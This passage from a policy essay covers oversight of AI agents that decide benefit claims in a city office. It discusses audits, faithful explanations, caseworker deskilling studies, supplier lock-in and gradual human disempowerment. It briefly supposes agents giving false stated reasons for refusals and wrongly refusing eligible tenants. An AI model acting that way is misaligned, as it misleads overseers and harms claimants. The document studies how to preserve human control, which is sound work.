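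Before launch, caseworkers and claimants test a working version of the agents on old claims, including ones the office originally got wrong. Participants can reject a feature or propose another. The city then introduces the agents in a randomly chosen half of its districts and, for six months, compares errors, delays and successful appeals there with those in the other half.

### Understanding and contesting a decision

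Many public bodies that use algorithms rely on a human to make the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that supports decisions on benefits and appears in a public register of algorithms. According to the register, caseworkers make the decisions. But caseworkers may feel compelled to accept a result that they or their managers see as objective, so someone entitled to benefits may not get them. A public body can test whether caseworkers check the tool's results by planting wrong refusals among them.

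*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents make people worse at overseeing them, and that further training could reinforce the problem. In the benefits office, caseworkers who had stopped checking would approve bad refusals. If the supplier then used those approvals as training data, the agents would learn to make more bad refusals.

*AllotNet* (2026), on the allocation of humanitarian aid, proposes that a system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. This is a good rule for the benefits office, but it needs a deadline, because the tenant could still lose their home if an agent left their claim in the queue for six months.

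The EU's AI Act supports part of this approach. It classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and requires effective human oversight of them. *AllotNet* notes that when a charity uses the same kind of system for its own cases, the system falls within this category only if the charity is acting on behalf of a public authority.

An explanation also has to be true. If the agent's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the applicant's income was too high, the auditor can lower the income in a test copy and run the claim again. If the agent still refuses it for the same reason, the stated reason was probably false. This check is harder when several facts together led to the refusal.

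The office must also have enough staff to hear objections. If the agents recommend refusing 800 claims a month and each recommendation takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 267 hours. A hundred appeals at three hours each take another 300. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in demand on public services. Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. The same increase would bring the office 55 more appeals a month, which would take 165 more hours, or about one and a half more caseworkers.

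Charging a fee for each appeal would deter the people who most need the money, though it would be the quickest way to reduce the number of appeals. Some of the extra appeals may also be justified ones from tenants who previously didn't know how to write an appeal. The city should therefore test its 15-day deadline with a simulated surge and reserve money for temporary staff.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

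The requirement for unaided work is based on the assumption that caseworkers will lose skill without practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a short-term version of this assumption in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second and better-controlled of their two experiments on fractions, some participants could use an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the next three problems, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 77%.

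The loss was concentrated among participants who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them might explain part of this gap. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly cautions that such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

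Research on experienced professionals gives mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their hospitals introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to the study, including that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

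A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The result does not rule out a moderate loss of skill, and the trial had no group of doctors who never used AI.

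The city has good reason to check whether caseworkers are forgetting how to assess a claim, although the evidence does not show that they will. With 400 unaided decisions and an accuracy of about 94%, the office can measure accuracy to within roughly 2.3 percentage points. It could reduce the share of unaided claims if skills held up for two years, and increase that share if skills declined.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, notes that each delegation may be reasonable even as repeated delegation erodes a skill, and that the most direct remedy is to restore the lost practice. The software can also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people left less of the thinking to an AI assistant when feedback made them consider their reliance on it. The office's software could ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

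New caseworkers need more protection than experienced ones because those who join after the agents arrive have no earlier skill to preserve. The accuracy test might not detect this lack of skill while most of the team is experienced. The office could have recruits handle all their claims without the agents for their first six months.

### Changing the rules or the supplier

An institution can lose authority without deciding to give it up. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in newsrooms, describes two such shifts. Journalists gradually defer to language models as part of their routine, and technology companies gain influence because newsrooms depend on their systems. The review also warns that asking journalists to take part in design can be a token gesture if it leaves these relationships unchanged.

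The shift inside the benefits office might begin when supervisors use the agent's answers to settle what an unclear rule means. After a few years, the agent's interpretation has become the city's policy, although no councillor voted for it. The office can guard against this by keeping its own written interpretation of each rule and sending disputed cases to a panel of caseworkers and claimants' representatives.

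The shift of control to an outside supplier becomes clear when the city tries to leave. A contract may let the city cancel in 90 days, but that right is of little use if the supplier owns the instructions the agents follow when applying the rules. The annual rebuilding test would reveal this problem while the city still had a working system.

The drill shows how much the service depends on the agents. Twenty caseworkers with six hours a day for casework can decide 80 claims, or 40% of the usual 200. In five days the office would fall 600 claims behind, which the agents could clear afterwards. If the council withdrew the agents permanently, the backlog would grow by 2,400 claims a month until the city had hired and trained 30 more people. The council can switch the agents off at any time, but it needs a plan for finding those people to keep them off.

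### Measuring human influence

These tests measure whether a group could act if it wanted to. Researchers have proposed other measures of human influence, mostly for individuals or whole societies.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for any that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm higher than average, so the benefits office should not rely on satisfaction surveys to judge whether people are keeping control.

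Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want. This distinction makes sense for individuals, but a city has to consider what happens when the equipment fails or its owner raises the price. For example, the council still needs somebody who knows the housing rules, even if individual caseworkers may be happy to forget them.

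*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index for a person who takes advice from AI:

Disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

Both terms use the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have scored 70 points alone and can expect 60 with the adviser, the index is 10. The comparison is clear in a mathematical model, but a city has no agreed scale for scoring its goals. The drill allows a cruder comparison that anyone can check, between the 200 claims a day staff could once decide without AI and the 80 they can decide now.

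*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives human agency a value from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A country in which one company's directors controlled every AI system might score well if the measure counted any human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest society-wide indicators, such as AI's share of the economy, measured separately from the shares of labour and capital. These could reveal a trend that no single office would notice, but they wouldn't show an office what to change.

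### Can well-designed systems add up to a society that governs itself?

The strongest reason to doubt this approach is that every city could pass its own tests while the country became unable to govern its benefits system. One city that withdraws its agents can hire caseworkers from its neighbours, but if all 300 cities have cut their staff from 50 to 20, few trained people are left to hire. Changing supplier has the same weakness, because a second company might take over one city's service in 90 days but could hardly take over all 300 at once.

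Competition also penalises the cities that keep the requirements. Checking refusals and handling 10% of claims unaided takes about 867 hours a month, the work of just over seven caseworkers. A mayor could promise to drop both and cut taxes, and voters might not notice the difference for years. A private company would probably face this pressure sooner, because its customers can leave.

The requirements also do not restore the staff's bargaining power. When 50 caseworkers decided every claim, a strike stopped the whole service. Now the agents could keep approving claims, so a strike would mainly delay refusals and appeals. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps for similar reasons, since the pressure to remove those limits grows as AI becomes more capable.

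In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that arguments of this kind underestimate how people respond. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. People interpret a new technology and organise for or against it, so its spread may stall or reverse.

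This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. The union agreements and strikes over AI in film and journalism show that people do resist. But resistance usually works because somebody needs the people resisting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to decline. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, which might not end with ordinary people in control.

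Design can make resistance more effective by preserving options for courts, legislatures and unions to use later. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. Benefits offices could carry on without SyRI, but a court might hesitate to stop a system if that would cause thousands of households to miss rent payments.

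The objection is therefore right that good design cannot secure society-wide agency by itself. Design still matters, because a legal right to withdraw a system is much less useful if nobody can do the work without the system.

### What engineers can do, and what needs a law or a union

Engineers can meet several of the requirements on their own. They can record the rule and facts behind each decision, build a test copy, randomly choose which claims are handled without the system's help, and export the city's data in a form another supplier can use. They can also build an off switch that sends unfinished claims to caseworkers with all the documents attached. Each is an ordinary engineering task with a pass-or-fail test.

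The office's managers have to provide the staff for checks on refusals, appeals and unaided claims, which would take about 1,167 of the remaining team's 2,400 hours a month. An engineer can write software that reserves 10% of claims for people to handle, but a manager under pressure to save money can change the setting to 1%.

A union agreement can prevent this by setting the share of claims that caseworkers decide unaided, the minimum number of caseworkers and their training time. It should also bar managers from using the planted cases to discipline individuals, or staff will have good reason to warn each other about them. Claimants cannot strike, so they need legal rights to a human decision, a prompt appeal and free help preparing it.

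Only the national arena can address problems that arise across cities. A legislature could apply the same requirements to every benefits office, so that none saves money by dropping them. It could pay for a national reserve of trained caseworkers and limit how many cities rely on the same supplier or underlying model. It could also require companies to hand over a city's records and instructions when a contract ends. These measures would create the kind of outside demand that helped make accessibility and privacy part of engineering.

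The order in which the city acts also matters. While the office still depends on 50 caseworkers, the union can refuse to cooperate with the new system until the city accepts the tests. If the union waited until only 20 were left, it would have much less bargaining power.
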